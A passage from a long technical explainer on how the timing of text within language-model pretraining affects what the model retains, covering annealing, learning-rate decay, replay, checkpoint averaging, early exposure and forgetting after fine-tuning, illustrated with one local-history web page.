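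In Soofi S, a medium-high page had no chance of appearing in the last quarter of the run, however many copies it had. A high-tier page that Droste and colleagues included once in the annealing pool was practically certain to appear there, because they trained on slightly more than the whole pool. They shuffled the text uniformly within each phase, so the page's position in that quarter was random, and it had about a 40% chance of falling in the last tenth of the run.

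Copies of the same text also tend to pass or fail together, because they get similar scores and go through the same topic filters. If a classifier rejects one copy of the footbridge page, it will probably reject the others. The formula assumes the copies are independent, so it greatly overstates how much extra copies raise the page's chance of being included.

A page can even come too late to affect the released model. MiniCPM's developers kept lowering the learning rate past the checkpoint they later fine-tuned, so text from the last part of that phase had no effect on the release. Droste and colleagues ran another 0.3 trillion tokens of annealing and discarded the result because it brought no clear improvement. The developers of OLMo 2 and the larger Olmo 3 model averaged several runs of the final stage, so a page in more than one run had several late positions, none of which had its full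 effect on the averaged model.

### What a writer can influence

The historian can let crawlers read the page and publish it early enough for the next crawl. Clear explanations, complete sentences and little repeated text should help the page pass many filters, though their effect on any one developer's score is a guess. If developers pick sites by hand, they are more likely to choose a respected educational or scientific site than a personal one. The best way to get the opening year itself into the final stage may be through a Wikipedia article, because several developers include Wikipedia in their final mixtures or use it to write questions.

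The writer has no control over the remaining steps. Developers sample eligible pages at random, and where those pages fall within a stage is also random. Company policy determines much of the rest, and even basic choices can be hard to find out. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) notes that public reports rarely say whether pretraining included instruction data at all. The developers trained two versions of their model, one with such data in the 400-billion-token decay phase and one without. A writer whose page was in the ordinary web text of both versions would have no way of knowing that it appeared alongside instruction data in only one.

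## When saving curated data for the end works

Developers save curated text for the end because they expect the model to benefit more from it there. Comparing a final stage that includes curated text with one that doesn't can't test this. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, for example, two runs started from the same checkpoint and lowered the learning rate over the same 50,000 steps. The run with 7% instruction data scored 51.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the run without it scored 43.8. The instruction data helped, but it might have helped just as much earlier. Researchers have to put the same amount of the same text at different points in otherwise identical runs to test the effect of position.

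Early work on timing, in 2024, tested methods similar to saving curated data for the end. Cody Blakeney and colleagues gave selected subjects a larger share of the text at the end of training, and Steven Feng and colleagues split pretraining into two phases. Liu and colleagues report that both approaches improved on training in a single stage. Feng's group also varied when the better mixture began, and according to Bergsma and colleagues, it worked best over the final 40% of the run.

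### Moving the same text through a run

Bergsma and colleagues kept the amount of curated text fixed and changed only its position. They trained models with 610 million weights on 50 billion tokens, of which 5 billion came from a code-rich mixture. GitHub code made up 30% of that mixture and none of the other 45 billion tokens. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, each of which received the code-rich text in a different tenth of the run. They measured the loss on new text from the code-rich mixture.

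Under all three schedules, text helped most when placed where the re-evaluation curve (the finished model's loss on each training batch) was lowest. Placing it there also helped more than spreading it evenly through the run.

One schedule cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its earlier value after 70% of the run. The code-rich text helped most before the cut, even though the ordinary loss kept falling afterward, which made the last 30% seem like the obvious place for the best text.

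With linear decay to zero, the curve was lowest slightly before the end of the run. Segments of a tenth are too coarse to test such a small difference, but a second experiment came closer to testing it. Bergsma and colleagues took a model with 3.9 billion weights that had already trained on 900 billion tokens. They raised the learning rate again and trained the model on another 18 billion tokens while the rate fell back to zero. Those 18 billion included 1.3 billion tokens with extra mathematics, placed either halfway through or at the very end.

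At all three peak learning rates tested, the model predicted new mathematical web text better if the extra mathematics had come halfway through. The differences were small, since the extra mathematics took up only 0.14% of the model's training steps. At the highest rate, the model finished worse than before the continued training, even with the better placement. Inserting the mathematics about 97% of the way through the original run worked as well as the best of these attempts and needed no additional training.

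The re-evaluation curve ranks positions within one run, but it is a poor guide for choosing between runs with different settings. Two models can retain their training text about equally well and still differ in how well they predict new text.

Bergsma and colleagues also offer an explanation for a puzzling result from Meta, which tried a final phase with the training questions from two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH. The Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights improved a lot, but the one with 405 billion did not. They point out that the larger model's final phase lasted only about three steps, with a learning rate that fell from 0.0000008 to zero. Updates from those steps contribute almost nothing to the finished model, whatever text they came from.

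That count relies on Meta's figure of 40 million tokens. If this is a misprint for 40 billion, the phase had about 2,500 steps. The learning rate would still have been very low, about 1/260 of the rate at which mid-training began for the smaller Olmo 3 model. But a model as large as Llama 3 405B may also have had little left to learn from such questions, so the result is weak evidence about position.

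### When the learning rate falls too soon

With most schedules, the learning rate is already low when the model trains on late text. *Index SLM Technical Report* compares a cosine schedule with a constant-then-decay schedule, each with and without a larger share of curated text in the last 10% of training. The constant-then-decay schedule with extra curated text had the highest average score. With the cosine schedule, adding curated text lowered the score slightly. The developers suspect that a model needs time to adapt to a new mixture, and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for this.

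In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens of web text, after a classifier had scored each document for quality. They compared three document orders: random, worst to best, and best to worst. At a constant learning rate, the worst-to-best order gave a clearly lower loss on new high-quality text than the random order did. When the learning rate fell towards the end of training, most of this advantage disappeared. The longer the decay lasted and the lower the final rate, the less the sorting helped.

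Each update combines a useful direction with noise from the batch. Lowering the learning rate reduces the noise, but it also shrinks the useful part. When the data is sorted from worst to best, the learning rate falls as the model reaches the best text.

Luo and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one is to lower the learning rate less. Sorted text worked best with a final rate of about a third of the peak, while shuffled text worked best with one close to zero.

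The other remedy is checkpoint averaging. The developer keeps the learning rate constant, saves several checkpoints near the end and averages their weights. Much of the noise differs between checkpoints and cancels out, but each update keeps its full size. Luo and colleagues usually combined the last six checkpoints, starting from the oldest and adding the others one at a time:

new average = 0.8 × old average + 0.2 × next checkpoint

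This rule gives the oldest checkpoint about a third of the total weight (0.8⁵) and the newest one a fifth. A plain average of the six did equally well, so the exact weights seem to matter little. The table shows average scores on eight standard tests.

| | Random order | Worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, then decay | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant rate, six checkpoints averaged | 49.94 | 50.95 |

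Neither change helped without the other, and together they gained only 0.39 points over the usual method. Combining sorted text, averaging, and a moderate decay raised the gain to 1.64 points.

In another experiment, the first phase used text of average quality and the second used better text. Sorting and averaging gained 1.2 points when Luo and colleagues sorted both phases, but brought no improvement when they sorted only the second. They suggest that when the worst pages come first, the model has time to forget them.

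Several of the same researchers later used this method in a much longer run. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens and sorted the last 960 billion. They sorted each source by its own quality scores and drew on all the sources throughout, so the mixture stayed about the same. With a decaying learning rate, the average score on 15 tests was 55.99 for random order and 57.17 for sorted order. Resuming from a late checkpoint at a constant learning rate and averaging six later checkpoints raised the score to 57.81.

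Most of that gain came from sorting, even though the learning rate was falling, whereas in the smaller experiment sorting brought no gain under decay. The researchers warn that test questions may have leaked into the later text, which could explain part of the difference, but an advantage remained after they fine-tuned both models on the same examples. The averaging result also depended on where the constant-rate part began. The researchers tried two starting points and kept the better one. The other scored 56.80, lower than sorting with ordinary decay.

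### Mixing general text back in

A developer can also mix general web text into the final stage, a form of replay, usually to keep the model from forgetting what it learned earlier. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that replay can also make the model better at the subject of the curated text.

They trained models with 150 million weights on a total of 4 billion tokens. They had only 4 million tokens of target text, which was either mathematics, code or instructions, and repeated it as often as this helped. In the standard version, the target text came last and on its own. With replay, new web text filled part of the final stage, which therefore began earlier. They measured the benefit as data efficiency:

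data efficiency = target tokens the standard version would need for the same loss / target tokens available

A value of 2 means the change helped as much as doubling the amount of target text. The table shows results for mid-training, where one learning-rate schedule covered the whole run.

| Target text | Replay in the final stage | Best arrangement, with target text also allowed earlier |
|---|---|---|
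| Code | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Mathematics | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Instructions | 2.06 | 4.80 |

Replay helped most when the model had seen no target text before the final stage, and it no longer helped when three-quarters of the target code came earlier.

The learning-rate schedule mattered much more. For mathematics, lowering the rate over only the last 10% of the run, instead of throughout, had the same effect as using 28 times as much target text. When Kotha and Liang fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, replay also raised success at navigating websites by up to 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%.

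Liu and colleagues also found that mixing in curated text earlier worked better than training on it alone at the end. They trained models on 128 billion tokens with a cosine schedule. One model with 160 million weights trained on 20% code from about 13 billion tokens onwards, and another trained only on code from 83 billion onwards. After fine-tuning on Python code, the first had a loss of 2.134 and the second 2.219, compared with 2.314 for a model pretrained without code. The second model did worse than the first even though it had trained on 45 billion tokens of code rather than 23 billion. It was also the worst of the three at predicting ordinary web text.

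Liu and colleagues then varied the starting point, from 12 to 105 billion tokens, and the share of code, from 10% to 80%. With the earliest starts, 80% code gave the lowest loss on code, as expected, since that model read about 93 billion tokens of code. But with the latest starts, 80% code did much worse than 10%.

A larger share of code also did not make up for introducing it late. The loss rose from each of these arrangements to the next, even though the later two contained more code than the first.

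| Start of the code mixture | Share of code | Total code |
|---|---|---|
| 42 billion tokens | 10% | 8.6 billion tokens |
| 63 billion tokens | 20% | 13.0 billion tokens |
| 84 billion tokens | 30% | 13.2 billion tokens |

Liu and colleagues suggest that a model becomes less able to adapt as pretraining goes on. The learning rate schedule is a simpler possible explanation, since a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of the peak rate has already fallen to about a third of the peak by 84 billion tokens. Their experiments can't separate the two explanations.

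The subject of the curated text also made a large difference. In a model with 1 billion weights, mixing in code lowered the loss by 0.286 after fine-tuning on Python. Mixing in better-filtered web pages changed the loss by no more than 0.002 on any of the four fine-tuning tasks. The footbridge page is closer to those web pages than to code. None of the four tasks tested local history, though, so a benefit there might not have shown up in the results.

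### Choosing the data and the learning rate together

More than 250 training runs in *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), from October, help explain why some experiments favour pure curated text at the end and others favour mixing. The researchers pretrained a model with 630 million weights on 200 billion tokens of web text, and then trained it on another 21 billion. In this continued training, 10%, 25% or about 48% of the text was curated mathematics. They kept the total amount of mathematics fixed and changed how concentrated it was. If *a* is the curated share of the whole continued training and *g* is its share in the final stage, then the final stage starts at

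starting point = 1 − *a*/*g*

If *a* = 10%, a final stage of pure mathematics covers the last tenth of the continued training, and one that is half mathematics covers the last fifth.

When the learning rate fell throughout continued training, mixing in the curated data earlier gave a lower loss on new mathematical text than saving it for a pure final stage, but when the rate stayed constant, the pure final stage did best. The researchers found the same reversal in a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion weights.

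The table shows how much is lost when the learning rate falls. Each figure is the learning rate summed over all the curated tokens, as a share of the same sum at a constant peak rate. The figures assume that 10% of the text is curated and that any decay is linear to zero.

| Curated share of the final stage | Final stage starts at | Constant rate | Decay throughout | Decay over the last 40% of the final stage |
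|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 100% | 5% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 100% | 10% | 80% |
| 25% | 60% | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 80% |

If the learning rate decays throughout training, saving curated text for a pure final stage reduces its summed learning rate to a tenth of what it would be if the text were spread evenly. Concentrating the text at the end doesn't reduce this sum when the learning rate is constant.

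A simplified mathematical model adds the effect of noise. For something that only curated text can teach, the final loss has two parts:

remaining error ∝ e^(−2λR)

remaining noise from time *s* ∝ η(*s*)² · e^(−2λR(*s*))

R is the sum in the table, R(*s*) is the part of it that comes after time *s*, and η is the learning rate. λ measures how strongly the curated text trains the feature, and is not the weight decay here. If the learning rate is constant, R is the same for every arrangement, so the position of the curated text affects only the noise. Placing all the curated text last removes the most noise because it makes R(*s*) as large as possible for every *s*.

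When the learning rate falls, placing curated text late also makes R smaller, so more of the original error remains. If the rate falls steeply enough, ending with a stage of only curated text is no longer best. Under further assumptions, the best order for a long run is web text alone, then a mixture with a growing share of curated text, and finally curated text alone.

The researchers then kept each arrangement of the text fixed and varied when the learning rate began to decay. In all 19 series of runs, the best results came from keeping the rate high after the curated text appeared and lowering it only near the end. The best decay they tested covered 10% to 40% of the curated window, which runs from the first curated text to the end of training.

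In the model with 630 million weights, the best decay covered 40% of the window when the mathematics began abruptly and 20% when its share rose gradually. The gradual window is twice as long, so the decay took about the same number of steps in both cases, or about 0.84 billion tokens with 10% mathematics. In the mixture-of-experts model, the best decay covered 20% of the abrupt window and 10% of the gradual one.

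Kotha and Liang's results can fit this pattern, even though they lowered the learning rate over only the last 10% of the run. That 10% was 400 million tokens, enough for 100 passes through their 4 million tokens of target text. With fewer passes, a final stage of only target text would begin after the rate had started to fall, and replay would move some of that text earlier, when the rate was higher.

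With a constant learning rate, the 630-million-weight model became worse at predicting ordinary web text as the mathematics became more concentrated. When the learning rate decayed throughout training, mixing the mathematics with web text improved prediction of both. In the mixture-of-experts model, switching abruptly to mathematics also made the division of work among the experts less even, while a gradual switch largely avoided this.

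### Curated text as less noisy text

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, approach placement through a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from the settings of the run. They assume that curated text differs from other text only in having less noise. Their law, derived for a much simpler model than a language model, is

excess loss ≈ t^(−s) + η ∫ K(t − τ) · σ²(τ) / b(τ) dτ

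The first term is what the model has not yet learned after training time *t*, where a larger *s* means an easier task. The second term is noise, where σ² is the noise in the text at time τ, *b* is the batch size, and K is the share of that noise left at the end. K is largest for the most recent text because training has had the least time to remove its noise.

The learning rate η is constant here, and the batch size changes instead. A larger batch averages out more noise, so raising the batch size has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

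Under the law, the best place for curated text in a given series of batch sizes is where K/b² is highest. If the batch size is constant, that is the end of the run. If the batch size grows in proportion to the square root of K, K/b² is the same everywhere and position makes no difference. This square-root growth is the best pattern for tasks where noise is the main obstacle, if all the text is equally noisy. For tasks where the model mainly needs more updates, the law again places curated text at the end, first in small batches and then in growing ones.

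Zhu and colleagues turned this into a recipe for mid-training. When the curated text begins, the developer cuts the batch size, holds it low for a while and then raises it. They tested the recipe on a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion weights and 108 billion tokens of mid-training text, cutting the batch from 4,096 sequences to 512 for the first quarter of those tokens. The model averaged 51.46 on 14 tests, compared with 49.76 for a constant-then-decay learning rate and 48.48 for a cosine schedule, both with a constant batch size.

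The benefit did not come only from making more updates. In an earlier comparison, training with a small constant batch made more updates than training with a batch that started small and grew, but scored lower (46.94 against 49.07). On ordinary pretraining text, starting with a small batch did slightly worse than starting with a larger one and increasing it. The recipe also made training take 10–20% longer.

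All of the mid-training runs placed the curated text at the end, so they show how to train on late text but do not test whether the end is the best place for it. The assumption about noise also does not cover curated text that teaches something web text lacks, as the mathematics did in the October experiments.

### What the experiments agree on

Most of these experiments favour placing curated text late if the learning rate is still high enough when the text arrives. They give little support for saving it until the rate is almost zero. Olmo 3's developers partly avoided this problem by raising the rate about sevenfold at the start of mid-training, but they then lowered it over the whole stage. If the October results carried over to a run of that size, it would be better to hold the rate steady for at least the first 29,000 of the smaller Olmo 3 model's 48,000 mid-training steps before lowering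 it. The October models were much smaller, though, and their curated text was mathematics or code, while Olmo 3's mixture also included web pages and reference text.

The experiments don't settle how much general text belongs in the final stage. The right amount seems to depend on how scarce the curated text is, whether the model was already trained on similar text, and when the learning rate starts to fall.

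These experiments also measure the effect of moving thousands or millions of pages together, not the trace of a single page, and they test the model on new text or benchmark questions. Even Kotha and Liang's 4 million tokens would fill about 3,500 pages the length of the footbridge page, and they trained their models on that text more than once. A final stage full of local histories might make a model better at predicting other local histories, but the model could still fail to give the year the footbridge opened. None of these experiments would have detected that failure.

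## When early text has the stronger effect

Early text can change what a model learns from everything that follows, and a skill the model starts learning early can last longer when someone later fine-tunes the model for another purpose. Late text still usually leaves the clearest trace in the finished model.

### Removing one example from one step

The most direct way to measure a page's influence is to repeat the training run without it. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) defined a version of this test that accounts for training order. They remove an example from the one step that used it, keep every other batch in place, and measure the change in the finished model's loss on some other text. Standard influence functions use only the finished model's weights, so they give two copies of a page the same score even if one appeared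 in the first hour of training and the other in the last.

Repeating a run for every example would be far too expensive, so Wang and colleagues estimate the result. For a model with a single weight, their formula is

change in loss ≈ ηₛ · gₛ · g · ∏ (1 − ηₖhₖ), with one factor for every later step *k*

Here ηₛ is the learning rate at the example's step, gₛ is the example's gradient at that step, and g is the finished model's gradient on the test text. Each later step shrinks the effect by an amount that depends on hₖ, the curvature of the loss on that step's batch. The formula closely resembles the AdamW coefficients, except that the curvature of later text replaces weight decay.

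Wang and colleagues then approximate the curvature from the gradients of the later examples, which gives a recursion:

lasting effect of an example = its own push − Σ (overlap with a later example × lasting effect of that later example)

An example's direct effect on the weights is its gradient times the learning rate. Two examples' gradients overlap more when they point in similar directions. Each example's value depends on the values of later examples, so the calculation starts at the last training step and works backwards.

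If a run includes three nearly identical accounts of the footbridge, and each pair has an overlap of 0.2, the last account keeps all of its influence, the second keeps 80% and the first keeps 64%. The first would keep all of its influence if the later accounts had nothing in common with it. It loses influence because the model would have learned the same thing from the others without it. Wang and colleagues distinguish this loss from forgetting. The model may still give the correct year for the bridge's opening, even though removing any one account would make little difference.

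They tested the method on a handwritten-digit classifier small enough to retrain. The method's estimates ranked the examples in much the same order as actually removing them and retraining did, while influence function scores correlated only very weakly with the retraining results.

They also applied it to a Pythia model with 410 million weights, trained on 1% of its usual dataset, and found three phases. Batches from a very short period at the start had exceptionally high influence on the model's loss on new text. Influence then stayed low for a long stretch before rising gradually until the end of the run. Wang and colleagues attribute the first phase to the large gradients at the start of training. These gradients shrink quickly, so later steps do less to erase the effects of the first ones. Later in training, gradients stay about the same size, and earlier examples lose more influence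 simply because more steps follow them.

### Why the first batches can matter without leaving a dip

Bergsma and colleagues dispute the first phase. Their AdamW coefficients and re-evaluation curves both suggest that specific early batches have very little influence on the final weights. They propose the curves as a simple check on more complicated influence methods.

The two methods measure different things, though.

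| | Order-aware influence | Re-evaluation curve |
|---|---|---|
| Text used for the test | New text | The training batch itself |
| Comparison | The run with and without one example | Batches from different points in one run |
| Optimizer in the calculation | Plain gradient descent | AdamW |

If an early batch helps the model learn where sentences end, the loss falls on every batch in the run. The whole re-evaluation curve then moves down, with no dip at the early batch's own position. So even when the curve shows that the model has no special advantage on its first batches, those batches may still have taught it something. The coefficients have a similar limit, because they leave out an early update's effect on later ones.

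The high scores at the start also need some correction. Wang and colleagues divided each batch's score by its learning rate, which is close to zero when warm-up begins. If a warm-up batch has 20 times the score of a later batch but 1% of the later batch's learning rate, its actual effect is a fifth as large. They also used plain gradient descent as a stand-in for Adam-type optimizers, which divide gradients by their typical size. Under plain gradient descent, a gradient ten times as large moves the weights ten times as far, but with AdamW the difference is much smaller. Large early gradients are therefore a weaker explanation for most language models.

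Experiments that change the training text are better evidence. Wang and colleagues trained the same Pythia model with a method that fills each batch with examples whose gradients align with those of a validation sample. Using this method only in the first phase, less than 4% of the run, gave about half the benefit of using it throughout. Using it in the first 2,000 steps and again after step 20,000 gave nearly all of the benefit.

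In Bergsma and colleagues' placement experiments, the warm-up took up exactly the first tenth of each run. Models that received the code-rich text during the warm-up predicted code better than models that never received it, so the early text had a lasting effect. But the first tenth was not the best position under any of the three learning-rate schedules, and spreading the text evenly worked better than placing it there.

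Both results can be right. Well-chosen text in the opening steps seems to improve the model's general ability to predict text. But if developers want the model to learn something specific, such as code, the opening steps are a poor place to put all of it.

### Early text that hinders later learning

Early text can also make later text harder to learn. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, call this primacy bias. They train two models on different text in the first phase and on the same text in the second, which consists mostly of the target text. The measure is the difference that remains once the models have stopped improving:

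primacy gap = final loss with other text first − final loss with target text first

The first experiments used small image classifiers of different widths. For 30,000 steps, some networks trained on correctly labelled images and others on images with random labels. All of them then trained for another 120,000 steps, three-quarters of them on correct labels and the rest on a new set of random ones. Narrow networks that had started with random labels remained clearly less accurate than those that had started with correct ones. This gap shrank sharply as the networks got wider and almost disappeared in the widest.

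Harwani and Zheng think that wide networks can learn the new data without changing the units they used for the early data, while narrow networks have to reuse those units. To support this, they compared the most active units at the end of each phase and found that the overlap generally fell as networks grew. But when they counted only the most active of these units, the overlap rose again in the larger networks.

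A further experiment used language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. The first half of training was either English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and the second half was three-quarters English in every run. At all three sizes, the models that didn't start with English finished with a substantially higher loss on English than those that did.

This is weaker evidence about order than it seems, because the models also trained on very different amounts of English. Harwani and Zheng tested a remedy they call Exposure Therapy, which replaces 30% of the batches throughout training with English from a fixed sample of the later text. This also changes the total amount of English, based on the shares calculated from their settings.

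| Share of English | First half | Second half | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| English first | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Other text first | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Other text first, with the remedy | 30% | 82.5% | 56% |

The English-first models trained on more than twice as much English as the others, and more English would probably have helped the largest model at any point in the run. Harwani and Zheng say the second half was largely long enough for the models to learn all they could, in which case the extra English wouldn't matter. But the largest model trained on only 1.4 billion bytes of text in total, or 1.4 bytes per weight, while the smaller Olmo 3 model trained on nearly 850 tokens per weight.

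The same numbers make it less likely that the language models ran out of capacity. Harwani and Zheng increased the amount of text with model size to keep capacity scarce, but the largest model had half as much text per weight as the smallest. They also used a constant learning rate and no weight decay, so nothing shrank the early updates.

The remedy lowered the English loss in every test at 1 billion weights. It also lowered the combined loss on English and the other text, although the models trained on less of the other text than before. In additional runs, English came first and the specialised text second, which is closer to normal practice. The remedy still generally helped. When the second phase contained no English, the remedy made almost no difference to how well the smallest model learned code and mathematics, but it still helped with German and Finnish.

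The image experiments are therefore better evidence for a primacy effect that depends on size. The language model results fit Liu and colleagues' finding that a larger share of code didn't make up for introducing it late, but neither study shows that the early text itself was the reason.

### Skills that survive later fine-tuning

After developers release a post-trained model, other people may fine-tune it. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested whether early exposure to a subject makes a model less likely to lose what it learned about that subject during this later fine-tuning.

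In their main experiments, they trained models with 135 million weights in three stages. They pretrained each model on about 10 billion tokens, mostly web text, and then trained it on up to 300 million tokens of music text or instructions. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 200 million tokens of something else, such as chemistry. In the early-exposure runs, they also mixed some or all of the second-stage text into pretraining, where the model saw it at most once.

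In one experiment, the second stage continued until each model stopped improving on music. Models with and without early exposure to music then had almost the same loss on it. After fine-tuning on chemistry, however, models with more early exposure had a lower loss on music. Testing only before the chemistry stage would have missed this effect.

Those models had also trained on more music in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second experiment with exactly one pass through the music text, divided between pretraining and the second stage. When more of the text went into pretraining, the models were worse at music immediately after the second stage but better at it after fine-tuning on chemistry. The researchers conclude that the best division puts some of the text in each stage.

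The researchers repeated the comparison with many training settings and four combinations of subjects. In models with 135 million weights, early exposure improved the trade-off between keeping the old skill and learning the new one for all four combinations. In models with 1 billion weights, it also improved the trade-off for music. It made no noticeable difference to the trade-off for the FLAN instruction set at this larger size, though the models kept more of their general ability. The trade-off did improve with a newer and more varied set of instructions.

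*Mix Early, Forget Less*, a 2026 ICLR paper, reports the same pattern when a few per cent of the pretraining text is relevant to the later skill. Its design is similar enough that it may be another version of the same study, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Feng and colleagues also looked for the effect in OLMo-2, a public model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the Allen Institute's instruction-tuned version on chemistry and measured how much worse it became on 50,000 of the instruction examples. It forgot less of the familiar examples, meaning those the base model had already predicted well. Among examples that the instruction-tuned model predicted equally well, it forgot about a quarter as much of the familiar ones as of the unfamiliar ones. However, the researchers did not control what the base model was trained on. Familiar examples may also be simpler or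 closer to ordinary text, which could make them harder to forget regardless of when the model first learned them.

### How equal skills can last unequally

A model's loss on music measures how well its current weights predict music. It doesn't measure how quickly those predictions get worse when the weights change. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* gives an approximation for the damage that a small change does to a model's pretrained ability:

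increase in loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature in that direction

The same reasoning applies to any skill the model has learned well. Suppose two models have the same loss on music and fine-tuning on chemistry moves each of them a distance of 0.5. If the curvature is 0.4 in one and 1.6 in the other, their losses on music rise by 0.05 and 0.20.

Feng and colleagues suggest why early exposure might reduce the damage. They analyse a simplified network with two layers, in which the strength of each feature is the product of a number in the first layer and a number in the second:

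strength of a feature = a · b

Training changes *a* in proportion to *b*, and *b* in proportion to *a*. If both are zero, neither can grow. A feature that is useful only for music stays at zero during ordinary pretraining, so it can't grow in the second stage. The network then has to learn music by changing features that it also uses for other subjects. Fine-tuning on chemistry changes those shared features again and damages what the network learned about music.

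A little music text in pretraining can be enough for the network to start learning the separate feature. If music makes up a share α of the text and the feature has strength β in music, its effective strength during pretraining is αβ, and the network learns it when αβ exceeds a threshold. Chemistry text doesn't activate this feature, so fine-tuning on chemistry doesn't change it.

This theory explains why the skill lasts longer, but it doesn't fully match the experiments. In the simplified network, early exposure adds an extra way to learn music, so it should also give a lower loss straight after the second stage, but the language models had nearly equal losses at that point. Real networks also start with random weights and have more complicated layers, so a missing feature is unlikely to stay at exactly zero. The theory is still useful for the idea that a model can learn the same skill through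 features that later training changes or through features that later training mostly leaves alone.

### Repeating specialised text throughout pretraining

Developers with a small, specialised collection of text usually save it for fine-tuning. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), the training-data company DatologyAI tested whether they should also mix it into pretraining. It used collections of music, mathematical proofs and chemistry, each about 300 million tokens long. Each collection made up between 0.1% and 5% of a 200-billion-token pretraining run for a model with 1 billion weights. At 5%, the model went through the collection about 33 times. The company then fine-tuned the model on the same collection until the loss on held-out text stopped falling.

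The table compares the result with ordinary pretraining followed by the same kind of fine-tuning. The last column shows the share of the gap between the smaller model and an ordinary model with 3 billion weights that early mixing closed.

| Collection | Reduction in final loss | Reduction in pretraining tokens needed for the same loss | Share of the larger model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
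| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The differences in loss were small, but when specialised text made up 2% of the pretraining data, accuracy rose by up to 6 percentage points on a mathematics test and up to 4 on a music theory test. The models also lost less of their general ability during fine-tuning.

DatologyAI attributes the gain mainly to less overfitting. During pretraining, the specialised text is mixed with general text, which keeps the model from fitting the specialised text too closely. During fine-tuning, the model trains on the specialised text alone, and its loss on new text from the same subject starts to rise after about five passes. A model that has already trained on the subject needs less fine-tuning. Even the model that had already trained on the music data 33 times overfitted less during fine-tuning than the one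 training on it for the first time.

Replaying general text during fine-tuning doesn't have the same effect as early exposure. When general text made up 10% or 20% of the fine-tuning mixture, the models with early exposure still did better at every setting. A model with early exposure and no replay did better than one with 10% replay and no early exposure.

When there was less specialised text, starting later worked better. For a collection of 30 million tokens, DatologyAI pretrained on 180 billion tokens without it, then on 20 billion tokens of which it made up 1%. This worked better than mixing the collection in from the beginning at any of the shares tested. The researchers attribute this to overfitting from too much repetition in the early mixtures. But 1% of 20 billion tokens is the same amount as 0.1% of 200 billion, or about seven passes over the collection, so repetition alone can't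 explain why the late start beat the 0.1% mixture. With a collection of only 3 million tokens, the late mixture still overfitted badly.

The best share also depended on the length of pretraining. For the 300-million-token music collection, 10% worked best in runs of under 30 billion tokens, while 2–5% was best at 200 billion. The researchers describe the loss on new music as a falling part plus a rising part:

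loss on new text = loss on the training text + gap due to overfitting

The first part keeps falling as training continues, and the second keeps growing. A larger share of music speeds up both changes, so a high share can give better results in a short run but worse results in a long one.

Early mixing helped more when the subject was rare in the general text. In an English-to-Japanese translation experiment, the gain rose from about 2% to 5% as the share of Japanese in the general text fell from 10% to 0.1%. Early mixing would probably help less with a collection of English local histories, because ordinary web pages already contain much similar writing.

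The gain from early mixing also grew with model size, up to 3 billion weights. In Harwani and Zheng's image experiments, the harm from unhelpful early data shrank with size. These results don't conflict, because model size needn't affect the benefit and the harm in the same way.

The early mixtures tested by Feng and colleagues and by DatologyAI ran through all of pretraining, so some of the text also came near the end. Neither group tested text that appeared only at the beginning. Their experiments are good evidence against saving all of a specialised collection for the last stage, but they don't show that its first appearance had more effect than its later ones.

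### Annealing for a model that forgets less

How developers run the annealing phase also affects how much a model forgets afterwards. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining* tested this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that looks for weights where small changes do little harm. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient to the original weights. This takes about twice as much computation per step as ordinary training.

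The researchers took an OLMo-2 model with 1 billion weights that had trained on 4 trillion tokens. They mid-trained one copy on another 50 billion tokens with AdamW, as is ordinary, and a second copy on the same number with SAM. After they fine-tuned both copies on mathematics problems, the SAM copy had lost 31% less of its earlier performance on standard tests than the AdamW copy. When they instead compressed the weights to 4 bits each, which makes a model cheaper to run, the SAM copy lost 40% less. Because they used SAM only in mid-training, it added little to the total training compute.

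In smaller models, changing the learning rate alone also helped. The researchers trained a model with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens and varied the length of the final learning-rate decay. A decay over 20% of the run gave the lowest pretraining loss, but a decay over 5%, the shortest they tried, gave the best trade-off between learning to write code and keeping general ability. Higher peak learning rates also improved this trade-off, even where they made the base model worse. Yano and colleagues similarly found that models pretrained without learning-rate decay did better after fine-tuning.

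More pretraining can make a model perform worse after finetuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Finetune* describes a model with 1 billion weights that performed over 2% worse on several standard tests after instruction tuning when it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. The paper attributes the difference to weights becoming more sensitive to any change as pretraining continues.

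These experiments measure general ability, so a writer can't use the 31% and 40% reductions to estimate how much longer a particular page would last. But the experiments do show that a text's position isn't enough to predict what survives, because two models trained on the same late text in the same order can still lose different amounts of knowledge during fine-tuning.

### The early text itself still fades

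Early training can have a lasting effect even after the model has mostly forgotten the early examples. In Harwani and Zheng's image experiments, networks of every size became much less accurate on the random labels they had learned in the first phase. Yet the narrow networks that had started with those labels were still worse at the correct ones than narrow networks that had not.

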